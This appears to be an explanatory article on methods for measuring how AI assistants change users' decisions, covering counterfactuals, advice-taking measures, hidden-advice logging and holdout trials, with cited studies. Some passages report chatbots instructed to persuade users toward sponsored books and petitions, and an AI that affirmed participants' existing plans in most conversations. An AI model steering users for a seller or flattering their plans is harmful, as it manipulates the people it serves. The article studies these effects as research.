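# Measuring how much an AI assistant changes its users' decisions over months

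## What it means for an assistant to change a decision

An AI assistant's effect on its users' decisions is the difference between what they decide with it and what they would have decided without it, or with a different assistant. People now ask chatbots ordinary questions about money, health, work and relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

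An assistant here means a consumer chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and gives ChatGPT and Character.AI as examples. A shop's chatbot also counts, since customers talk to it and get recommendations from it. A decision is a choice among options that commits the person to something, such as taking a job, seeing a doctor, or keeping a sum of money instead of giving it away. Doing nothing can also be a decision, as when someone talks to a chatbot about resigning and then stays in the job.

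An assistant can change a decision for better or worse. A chatbot's advice may lead one user to see a doctor in time and another to buy something useless. Researchers need further measurements to distinguish guidance (influence that helps people decide better by their own goals) from steering (influence that moves them for other reasons).

### Five things that studies measure

Many studies of AI influence record something other than a decision. Their measures fall into five kinds, illustrated here by a user who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a sore knee.

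| What researchers measure | In the case of the sore knee |
|---|---|
| Belief | The user rates how serious the problem is |
| Stated intention | The user says they will book an appointment |
| Reported action | Three weeks later, the user says they went |
| Recorded action | The clinic has a record of the visit |
| Outcome | The knee heals, or the user feels better |

Reported and recorded actions are direct evidence of decisions. The other measures could substitute for them if all five changed together, but there is fair evidence that they don't.

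An assistant's effect on people's beliefs can be a poor guide to its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which chatbots were instructed to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with people who chatted to an AI about something neutral, these people were more likely to sign, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signatures. Across 15 versions in the earlier experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence on its own, because 15 data points leave room for a moderate correlation. The stronger evidence is that a prompt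 asking for plenty of facts ranked among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but last for signatures.

Intentions are closer to actions, but people often don't act on them. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise did not. Experiments that change people's intentions are more relevant here. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 such experiments, in which medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

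People's reports of their own behaviour can also be inaccurate. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used AI and then handed over their chat histories. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and as a group they underestimated how often they asked subjective personal questions. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks; the actual rate was 47%. Both results concern the use of AI, not what people decided afterwards, but someone who misjudges how often they consult an assistant probably can't report reliably how its answers changed their decisions.

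Outcomes come after decisions and can stay the same even when decisions change. Luettgau and colleagues gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, yet their well-being was no different from that of people who had chatted with an AI about hobbies. The well-being result doesn't show that everyone's decisions stayed the same.

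### The decision nobody sees

Statisticians describe causal effects with *potential outcomes*. When a user chooses between option A (scored 1) and option B (scored 0), Y1 is the decision the user would make with the assistant, and Y0 is the decision the same user would make at the same moment without it. The assistant's effect on this user is Y1 − Y0, which is 1 if the assistant moved the user to A, −1 if it moved the user to B, and 0 if the user would have chosen the same option either way. For someone who used the assistant, Y0 is the *counterfactual decision*.

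Researchers can observe only one of Y0 and Y1 for any given decision. If a person asks a chatbot about a job offer on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, we can't see what they would have decided without asking. Putting the same choice to them a week later doesn't recover Y0, because they have already read the advice. Asking them what they would have done only produces a guess. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calls this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and describes the usual way around it, which is to estimate averages instead of individual effects. Researchers can average Y1 over people who had the assistant and Y0 over comparable people who did not. The difference between those averages is the *decision effect*.

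### Compared with what?

An assistant's effect on a decision depends on the alternative it is compared with, and having no assistant is only one such alternative. It is also a vague one, since a person without a chatbot may use a search engine or call a friend. A company choosing between two versions of its product wants to know how users' decisions differ between them. Someone worried about whose interests the advice serves will want to compare decisions when the same assistant recommends A with decisions when it recommends B.

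These comparisons can give very different results for the same product. Suppose an assistant recommends A to half of its users and B to the other half, and everyone follows the advice. If users would have split evenly anyway, half choose A with or without the assistant, so comparing the assistant with no assistant gives an effect of zero. Yet switching any user's recommendation would switch that user's choice. Similarly, if two rival assistants give identical advice that nobody would have thought of alone, comparing them with each other gives an effect of zero, however much they both change users' decisions.

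In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 readers of e-books to choose a book to keep. They measured a recorded action, the book each person selected.

| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
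| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |

Replacing the search engine with the neutral chatbot raised the share of choices that went to sponsored titles by 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Replacing it with the persuading chatbot raised that share by 38.8 points, 34.4 more than the neutral chatbot did. Because the sponsored titles were a random fifth of the titles, they would have received about 20% of choices without any promotion, so promotion in the persuading condition added roughly 41 points. The measured effect of a chatbot on what people buy therefore depends on the comparison, and the large figures all come from a chatbot instructed to sell.

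A null result also needs careful interpretation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and their choice was binding if they won. Some first talked it over with an AI, some with another person, and some had no advice. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could have been due to chance.

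When the two kinds of adviser named a sum, they also suggested nearly the same amount on average, £36.70 and £35.90, so comparing them would show little even if participants had followed every suggestion. The comparison with no advice is more interesting, but the evidence there for "no effect" is weak. The researchers calculated that the data favour it by only about 2.4 to 1.

Luettgau and colleagues' trial had no group without an AI. Its control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies, and 59.5% of them also reported following advice from that conversation. The 16-point difference between 75.6% and 59.5% is not the effect on decisions, because the control group was reporting on different advice. Nobody measured how many of them would have made the career or health decisions that the other chatbots recommended.

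### Confounding, and what randomization does about it

*Confounding* makes it hard to measure an assistant's effect by comparing people who use one with people who don't. Some other factor may influence both the use of the assistant and the decision, so that the two go together without one causing the other. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both.

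People who follow advice also differ from people who don't. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who reported following the advice also reported greater gains in well-being. The researchers warn that a person who is ready to change their life may be more likely both to follow a chatbot's suggestions and to feel better for reasons unrelated to them. The hobby group showed the same pattern, which supports this warning.

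Randomization deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the assistant. The two groups then have roughly equal shares of motivated people, isolated people, rich people and people with traits that no researcher thought to ask about. The average decision in the group without the assistant can therefore stand in for the missing Y0 of the group with it. A company can make this comparison for a product in use by withholding the assistant from a random group for a period, which is called a holdout.

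Random assignment protects against confounding only in comparisons between the assigned groups. Users who have the assistant still choose whether to follow its advice, so any comparison between those who follow it and those who don't can be confounded.

### How many decisions changed?

If 70 of 100 users do what an assistant advises, the *advice-following rate* is 70%. But suppose 50 of those 70 would have done the same thing without the advice, and the 30 who ignored it would not have chosen the advised option anyway. Then the assistant changed 20 decisions, and reporting its influence as 70% would overstate it by a factor of 3.5.

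This calculation uses what each person would have done, which no experiment can show. An experiment provides two group averages, which are not enough to count changed decisions. Suppose 60% of users choose option A with the assistant and 50% choose it without. The average shift of 10 points could come from 10% of users moving to A while nobody else changed, or from a large number moving to A and a slightly smaller number moving away, with most of the changes cancelling out.

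To find the limits, let *x* be the percentage of users whom the assistant moved from A to B. The net shift is 10 points towards A, so the percentage it moved from B to A is *x* + 10. In total, 2*x* + 10 percent of users changed their decision.

- The smallest possible *x* is 0, which gives 10%.
- The largest possible *x* is 40. Everyone who moved from A to B ends up choosing B, and only 40% of users choose B with the assistant. This gives 2 × 40 + 10 = 90%.

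Both extremes fit the experimental result perfectly:

| Choice without the assistant, then with it | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 50% | 10% |
| B, then A | 10% | 50% |
| A, then B | 0% | 40% |
| B, then B | 40% | 0% |
| **Changed in all** | **10%** | **90%** |

Kallus gives the general rule. If *p*0 is the share of users choosing A without the assistant and *p*1 the share with it, the share who moved away from A is at least the larger of 0 and *p*0 − *p*1, and at most the smaller of *p*0 and 1 − *p*1. These limits would remain even with infinitely many users. Better randomization wouldn't narrow them either because, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains, random assignment carries no information about how the two potential outcomes are related in one person. If the 70 and the 50 above had come from an experiment, the same rule would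 have allowed anything from 20 to 80 changed decisions per 100 users.

The 90% end is far-fetched, since the assistant would have to change nearly everyone's mind, some towards A and others away from it. Knowing something about the users beforehand can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose half of the users lean strongly towards A, and 90% of them choose it without the assistant and 95% with it. In the other half, the figures are 10% and 25%. The overall averages are still 50% and 60%, but at most 5% of the first half and 10% of the second can have moved away from A, which is at most 7.5% of all users. The share of changed decisions is now between 10% and 25%.

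Another method is to log each user's first answer before the advice appears. Maier and colleagues did this in their two advice groups. The average donations barely differed, but a few individuals changed theirs by more than £50. In the group with human advisers, one person raised their donation by £72 and another lowered theirs by £97. These figures still only compare an earlier answer with a later one, and some people might have changed their minds in the few minutes between them without an adviser.

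### Why the horizon is months

Nearly everything above is based on single conversations. Mitchell and colleagues note that even the controlled trials that follow people over time typically last only weeks. People who use an assistant for a year get advice from it many times, and there are reasons to expect the hundredth conversation to affect them differently from the first. Li and colleagues suggest several, which they present as mechanisms to investigate rather than findings: an answer may gain credibility through repetition, a request may become more persuasive once the user trusts the system, and a mistaken assumption in the assistant's memory can shape its advice in later sessions.

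Two early studies found that some effects of using an AI grow with repetition and others fade, though neither measured decisions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose from day to day, as did feelings of closeness and self-reported uptake of its advice. They rose no faster when the assistant remembered earlier sessions. These measures are all self-reports, and everyone in the study used an AI, so the rise can't be compared with any change in people who did not. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better in the moment with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it, but the advantage shrank with repetition, and after a month their emotional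 and social health was no different.

A trial will also record few major decisions, because they are rare. People choose what to eat every day, but they choose whether to change jobs, move house or have an operation only a handful of times in their lives. If 2% of users face a job offer in a given month, a trial with 1,000 users will record about 20 such decisions in one month and about 120 in six.

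Over months, the counterfactual becomes harder to define. Users' goals change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so a user's earlier decisions are a poor substitute for what the same user would decide now without the assistant. "Without the assistant" can also mean either that a long-time user has no access to it today or that the user never had it. Someone who has absorbed six months of advice about saving may keep saving when the assistant is switched off. The assistant's effect would then seem to be zero when measured against a day without access, but could be large when measured against six months without it.

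## Advice followed and decisions changed

An advice-following rate includes people who would have done the same thing without the advice. An assistant can therefore raise the rate without changing any decisions, by recommending what its users already plan to do. For example, someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking of joining a gym, gets an encouraging reply and then joins has followed its advice, but they might have joined anyway. To find out whether the advice changed the decision, researchers need a record, or at least an estimate, of what the person would have chosen without it.

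### A trial of personal advice

The 75.6% advice-following rate comes from a trial run in July 2025 by Luettgau and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Each participant picked a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three settings for GPT-4o: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth was a control in which participants talked about a hobby or interest. A second AI model screened the chatbot's messages and triggered a rewrite of any that looked harmful, so the results apply to a more closely supervised chatbot than most people use.

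About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed advice from the conversation. Of the three settings, only the chatbot's access to personal details reliably affected their answers, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers randomized this setting, so the access caused the increase in reported advice-following. They suggest that it let the chatbot fit its advice to the person's situation, which made the advice more useful and easier to carry out. But a chatbot that knows more about someone may also be better at guessing what they will do anyway, and advising that. This would raise the rate without changing anyone's decisions, and both explanations are consistent with the trial's results.

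The researchers also looked at whether people were more careful when more was at stake. An AI model rated the most important piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming. These ratings were not reliably related to whether people followed the advice, and people reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. They were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that users don't become more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

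That may be right, but the ratings covered only one piece of advice per conversation, and participants may have acted on another. Someone whose chatbot suggested both resigning and updating their CV could truthfully report following its advice after only updating the CV.

People were more likely to follow advice that they had rated as surprising. Surprising advice is less likely to match an existing plan, so this correlation is evidence that some decisions changed. The evidence is weak because the researchers didn't randomize how surprising the advice was.

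Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, this difference had disappeared. By then, people whose chatbot had their personal details had slightly better well-being than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group. In every condition, about 6–8% of participants had developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety.

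### What the 16-point gap contains

The advice conditions and the hobby group reported on different advice, so the 16-point gap between them does not measure changes in decisions. It may not even show that personal advice is more influential than advice about hobbies.

Both figures are self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The gap between the groups could still be about right if both exaggerated equally, but people who spent 20 minutes discussing a serious problem may feel more obliged to say they did something about it than people who chatted about gardening.

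The two groups also received different amounts of advice. The hobby chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and the others made more. If people answered yes after following any one suggestion, more suggestions would mean more chances to say yes. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of acting on any given suggestion, whatever its topic. The chance of acting on at least one is then 59% with four suggestions (1 − 0.8⁴) and 74% with six (1 − 0.8⁶). These invented numbers show that a gap of about this size could appear even if personal advice were no more influential than advice about hobbies.

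The advice's effect on decisions depends on how many people with similar problems would have done what the chatbots recommended anyway. If 40% would have, the advice produced a net shift of about 36 people per 100. If 70% would have, the net shift was about 6 per 100. The trial's results are compatible with either percentage.

### Convincing advice and actual donations

Maier and colleagues measured a decision directly in their donation experiment and found that people's opinion of an adviser can differ greatly from its effect. Neither the AI, ChatGPT-5.5, nor the human advisers had a detectable effect on donations. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, which is a large difference by the usual standards of psychology. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words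 and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

One possible reason, based on the chat logs, is that the AI affirmed what the participant was planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how much to donate to charity, its answer was the full £97 in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70. It had apparently adapted its advice to each participant, and people can find advice very convincing when it agrees with their plans, even if it changes little about what they do.

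So neither a high advice-following rate nor a high persuasiveness rating is good evidence that an assistant changes decisions. The experiment is limited, though, because it involved one small decision after a conversation of about four minutes. People who ask for advice because they don't know what to do may be more open to influence.

### Logging the decision before the advice

Psychologists have long studied advice with the *judge-adviser* method, in which one person (the judge) makes a decision after hearing from another (the adviser). According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers began applying it to AI advisers in large numbers around 2020. In the version most useful here, the judge answers once before the advice and again afterwards. Extending this to real decisions gives a procedure that could be called *counterfactual decision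 logging*:

1. Before the assistant gives any advice, the user chooses among the options, including doing nothing, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The assistant gives its advice, and the system records which option it favoured, if any. This can't be taken for granted: in the donation experiment, the AI named a sum in only 64% of conversations.
3. The user chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.
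4. Some weeks later, the researchers check what the user did, from records if possible. Follow-up surveys and diaries are easier to arrange, but people misremember.

Suppose that 100 users ask about a job offer and the assistant advises all of them to accept it.

| First answer | Accept after advice | Decline after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accept (55 users) | 53 | 2 |
| Decline (45 users) | 12 | 33 |

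The advice-following rate is 65%, but 53 of those 65 users had already chosen to accept. Only 14 users changed their answer, 12 of them towards the advice. For yes-or-no choices like this one, researchers often report the *switch fraction*, which is the share of people who adopt the advice among those who first disagreed with it. Here it is 12 out of 45, or 27%. Measuring whether those people were right to switch requires knowing the correct answer. The fourth step could reduce the number again. If only 9 of the 12 took the job, the other 3 changed only their stated intention.

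Confidence ratings pick up effects that the table misses. A user who goes from 55% to 95% sure of accepting has not changed their answer but is now much less likely to reconsider when a friend raises an objection. The ratings also help identify people who were close to undecided and might have switched anyway.

Some of the 14 changes may have happened without the advice, so a study also needs a comparison group that answers twice with no advice in between. If 5 out of 100 people in that group switched from declining to accepting, it would be wrong to credit the assistant with all 12 such switches in the table.

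A user's first answer shows what they would choose at that moment, before consulting anyone, which may not be what they would have decided without the assistant. Many users would otherwise have looked for help elsewhere or taken more time to think, and some of them would have reached the same decision the assistant led them to. Using first answers as the baseline may therefore exaggerate the assistant's effect.

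Even so, recording people's first answers makes it possible to compare advisers more precisely. In the donation experiment, the published statistics imply that first answers accounted for about 69% of the variation in final ones. Adjusting for first answers can therefore improve precision about as much as tripling the number of participants.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a sum to save or a price to offer, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

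weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a user plans to save £200 a month, the assistant recommends £300 and the user settles on £230, the weight is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical average weight on advice in judge-adviser studies. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reported weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting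 task. Participants in these studies mostly estimate things they have no stake in, so the figures may not apply to decisions about their own money or health.

The formula fails in several situations, which the savings example can illustrate.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £300 | £230 | 0.3 | Ordinary case |
| £300 | £300 | £300 | undefined | The user already agreed |
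| £295 | £300 | £310 | 3 | A tiny gap inflated the weight |
| £200 | £300 | £340 | 1.4 | The user overshot the advice |
| £200 | £300 | £150 | −0.5 | The user moved away from the advice |

The second row matters most for estimating influence. When a user's first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave that user out. This excludes the users whose answers could not move any closer to the advice. If 60 of 100 users already agree with the assistant and the other 40 have an average weight of 0.4, a paper would report 0.4, whereas counting the 60 as zero would give 0.16.

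Very small gaps cause a similar problem, because a trivial change can produce a very large weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* excluded gaps of less than five units from its weight-of-advice figures. It also estimated reliance by fitting one equation to all the rounds, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps. The weight on the human expert was 0.55 by that method instead of 0.44, so readers need to know which calculation each study used before comparing results.

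*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that overshooting happens in about 6% of cases, and follows the common practice of resetting any weight above 1 to exactly 1. This discards information, because a user who saves more than the recommended sum may have been persuaded by the assistant's reasons for saving, and the capped figure would then understate the assistant's influence.

The same study takes absolute values of both differences in the formula, which is riskier. The user in the last row, who reacted against the advice and cut their savings to £150, would get a weight of +0.5, as if they had moved halfway towards it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* avoids that mistake by setting negative weights to zero, but this gives users who move away from the advice the same weight as those who ignore it. It seems better to keep the sign and report how many people moved away.

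Averages can also hide what individuals did. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it fully while the rest ignored it. The difference matters when a decision has a threshold. If a house costs £20,000 more than a buyer planned to pay, and the assistant advises paying it, a buyer who moves 30% of the way offers £6,000 more and still loses the house.

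### Hiding the advice from a random share of cases

Researchers can avoid asking users for a first answer if the system generates advice in every case but hides it in a random share of them. They can then measure what percentage of the people who didn't see the advice made the recommended choice anyway. Subtracting that from the percentage who followed the advice after seeing it gives the decision effect compared with no advice. In the earlier example, where 70% of users followed the assistant's advice, researchers could use this method to find that 50% would have made the same choice without it.

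If researchers hide an assistant's advice instead of switching the assistant off, they know which decisions the advice would have concerned. They can then look only at those decisions. Most of what people do in a month has nothing to do with their assistant, and including all of it would make a real effect hard to detect. The comparison is clean for the first piece of advice in each case. After that, users who have seen advice behave differently, and the system may give them advice that it would not have given users whose advice was hidden.

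The method suits systems that run in the background and volunteer advice. It is harder to use with chatbots, because someone who asks a question expects an answer. A company could have the chatbot reply with neutral information while a second copy writes a recommendation the user doesn't see. But that would measure the effect of a recommendation compared with neutral information, not compared with having no chatbot.

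### Clinicians in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field study that logged hidden advice in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Penda carried out the research with OpenAI, which funded it. The users were clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and an internship. Their professional decisions about patients differ from the decisions consumers make about their own lives, but the way the study recorded them is very relevant.

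Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April 2025. For the control group, the tool ran in what the researchers call shadow mode. It checked the notes and logged its responses in the same way but showed the clinicians nothing.

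The main measure of whether clinicians acted on the alerts was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the visit still found a serious problem. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. Without the hidden log, Penda would have known only that 80% of visits with the tool ended without a red alert, and not that 60% would have done so anyway.

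Clinicians' first decisions changed too. In the group with alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first check of at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%. In the control group, it stayed at 45–50%. The researchers conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The same decline appeared in the checks of the patient's history alone, which suggests that it wasn't only due to alerts about the history improving the diagnosis entered a few minutes later.

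Together, the two measures give a rough idea of where the effect came from. By the end of the study, 35% of visits in the group with alerts started red and 20% finished red, a drop of 15 points. The control group's share also fell during visits, from 45–50% to 40%, presumably because clinicians completed their notes as they went along. Subtracting that drop leaves 5–10 points for corrections prompted by alerts in the same visit. The other 10–15 points of the 20-point difference between the groups already existed when the tool first checked the notes. An experiment that hid alerts from the same clinicians in random visits would have missed most of this earlier difference, because they would have applied what they had learned in every visit.

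Not all of this change can be attributed to the AI's advice, though. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than the control group. Penda then sped up the software and began a campaign to get clinicians to use it, with coaching, local champions and individual reports comparing each clinician's left-in-red rate with their colleagues'. Only the group with alerts received those reports. The study therefore compares clinicians who had both the tool and the campaign with clinicians who had neither, and the campaign targeted the left-in-red rate, which the researchers also used to measure success.

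Clinicians could also have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool without treating patients any differently. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters in the group with alerts and 490 in the control group. The best evidence against this explanation comes from 108 physicians who rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing about the tool. They found about 7 fewer treatment errors and between 5 and 6 fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits in the group with alerts. But the physicians were judging written notes, not what happened in the room. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

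A later trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomized 103 clinical officers and disabled the tool for the control group, with no hidden logging of the alerts that group would have received. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The advice-following rate is therefore 77% if partial following counts, but there is no matching figure for clinicians who never saw the alerts, so we can't tell how much of that rate was due to the tool's influence.

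The same trial compared some decisions directly. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate treatment plans as appropriate in the group with the tool. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in whether clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure, but these estimates were imprecise. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted difference was compatible with chance. Changes in notes therefore seem easier to produce, or at least to detect, than changes in prescriptions or health.

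Hidden logging also raises an ethical problem. Korom and colleagues describe three incidents in the control group in which the tool logged red alerts that might have prevented the error if clinicians had seen them. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. The control group received Penda's ordinary care, and those patients would have had no alerts without the study. But anyone who hides advice about serious matters should decide beforehand which warnings the system will always show.

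### Whether asking first changes the decision

Penda got clinicians' first decisions without having to ask, because they already had to write up their plans. A consumer assistant would usually have to ask users for theirs, and asking could change what they do next. Users may want to stick to an answer they have committed to, or having to choose may make them think harder and notice weaknesses in their plan before the assistant responds.

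*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* offers some support for the idea that asking people for their own estimate first makes them less responsive to advice. It describes one explanation in which people give advice so little weight because they anchor on their first estimate, and so think less about the advice and adjust too little. If that is correct, the typical weight of 0.3 is partly due to how it is measured, and an assistant could have more influence on people who come to it with no answer in mind. But there are several other explanations, and this one concerns numerical estimates more than everyday decisions.

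In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues asked for a first answer only in the two groups that received advice. Comparing them with the group that received no advice therefore combines the effect of the advice with the effect of being asked for a first answer. If the question raised donations and the AI's advice lowered them, the two effects could partly cancel out.

One remedy is to ask only a random subset of users, which limits any distortion to that subset. Comparing their final decisions with everyone else's shows whether the question changed those decisions. Randomizing the question and the advice separately is better still, and produces four groups. The table gives an invented example, with the share of users in each group who choose the option the assistant recommends.

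| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Decision effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Not asked | 50% | 64% | 14 points |

In this case, asking first would have hidden nearly half of the assistant's influence. Researchers should estimate the effect from the users they didn't ask, and use the users they did ask to learn which kinds of people switched and how sure they had been. Comparing only the two groups that saw the advice would show that the question mattered, but not why. The question might have made people resist the advice, or it might have moved them away from the recommended option whether or not they saw the advice.

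The study would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference between these two effects, researchers would need about 2,100 users in each group, or 8,500 altogether. A company with millions of users could manage this easily, but few academic experiments could.

A study lasting months would also need some users whom the researchers never ask to state a choice before seeing the advice. Users who are asked every time may, after several months, get into the habit of deciding first even when nobody asks.

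## Withholding the assistant at random

A holdout is a random group of users who go without the assistant for a period. Researchers can use it to see what people decide without the assistant, and nobody has to state a choice beforehand. Comparing the holdout with users who keep the assistant also covers decisions that no log would connect to it, such as raising a pension contribution two months after a conversation about debt.

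These designs are older than chatbots. Companies withheld search adverts at random to find out how many customers would have bought anyway, and economists paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram for several weeks.

### Four ways to vary access

A company launching a new feature can withhold it from a small random group, perhaps 1% of its users, for six months or more. The software assigns each account to a group once and keeps it there. This works well for a chatbot inside a larger product, such as a shop or a banking app, because the company's own records show what people bought or saved. It works less well when the assistant is the whole product, because the company sees little of what people do after they close the chat, and a user who loses access will probably open a rival's chatbot.

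In a paid deactivation, researchers pay existing users to stop using all AI assistants, not just the one being studied. Only people willing to stop for the amount offered take part, so the most dependent users are likely to be missing.

Researchers can also grant access at random to people who don't have it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes such a trial at Alibaba, which gave some of 5,940 new customer-service agents an assistant that suggested replies. The trial measured the agents' performance at work, not their personal decisions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that fewer and fewer people have never used AI, which is making similar trials of consumer chatbots harder to run.

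With random encouragement, everyone keeps their access to the assistant, and researchers try to get a randomly chosen group to use it more by offering a free trial, a tutorial or a reminder. Most people ignore reminders, so this group may end up using the assistant hardly more than the other users.

Withholding an assistant from long-time users measures the effect of losing it. Giving newcomers access comes closer to measuring the effect of using it compared with never having had it, but the result applies only to people who had not chosen to use one.

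### The assigned-group effect and the correction for use

Some held-out users will get round the block, and some users with access will never open the assistant. Dropping both kinds of people from the analysis would be a mistake. The holdout would lose its keenest AI users while the other group lost its least keen, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers therefore compare everyone as assigned:

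assigned-group effect = average decision in the group with access − average decision in the holdout

This is the effect of offering the assistant. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide by the difference in use:

effect of use = assigned-group effect ÷ (share using an assistant in the group with access − share using one in the holdout)

Suppose 90% of the group with access use an assistant, 40% of the holdout use one anyway, and being assigned access has an effect of 2 points. The effect of use is then 2 ÷ (0.9 − 0.4), or 4 points.

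The division works because each group contains the same mixture of people. In this example, 40% would use an assistant in either group and 10% would use one in neither. Their behaviour doesn't depend on their group, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups. The whole 2-point difference must come from the other 50%, who use an assistant only if they have access, so the average effect on them must be 4 points. Economists call this the local average treatment effect. It doesn't apply to the 40% who would use an assistant in either group, who may well be the people who rely on AI most.

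The division is valid only under several assumptions:

- Chance decides who is in which group, and the groups differ in how much they use the assistant. If the difference in use is close to zero, the division turns small accidents into enormous estimates.
- Being in a group affects decisions only by changing use. A reminder to "ask our assistant about your pension" violates this, because it also reminds people that they have a pension. Paying people to give up AI violates it in any study of what they spend.
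- Nobody does the opposite of what the researchers intended, for example by using the assistant less because the reminders are annoying.
- One person's group does not affect another person's decisions.

The formula also treats use as all or nothing. A held-out user who asks a rival chatbot one question in six months counts the same as one who asks it something every day. Researchers can instead divide by the difference in the number of conversations. But this gives an average effect per conversation, and the tenth conversation about a house purchase may matter much less than the first.

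### How many users a holdout needs

A holdout has to be large because it covers every decision, including those on which users wouldn't consult the assistant. Suppose users consult the assistant on 10% of their decisions, and it moves 30% of those from option B to option A. Only 3% of all decisions change, so if the holdout chooses A in 50% of decisions, the group with access will choose it in 53%.

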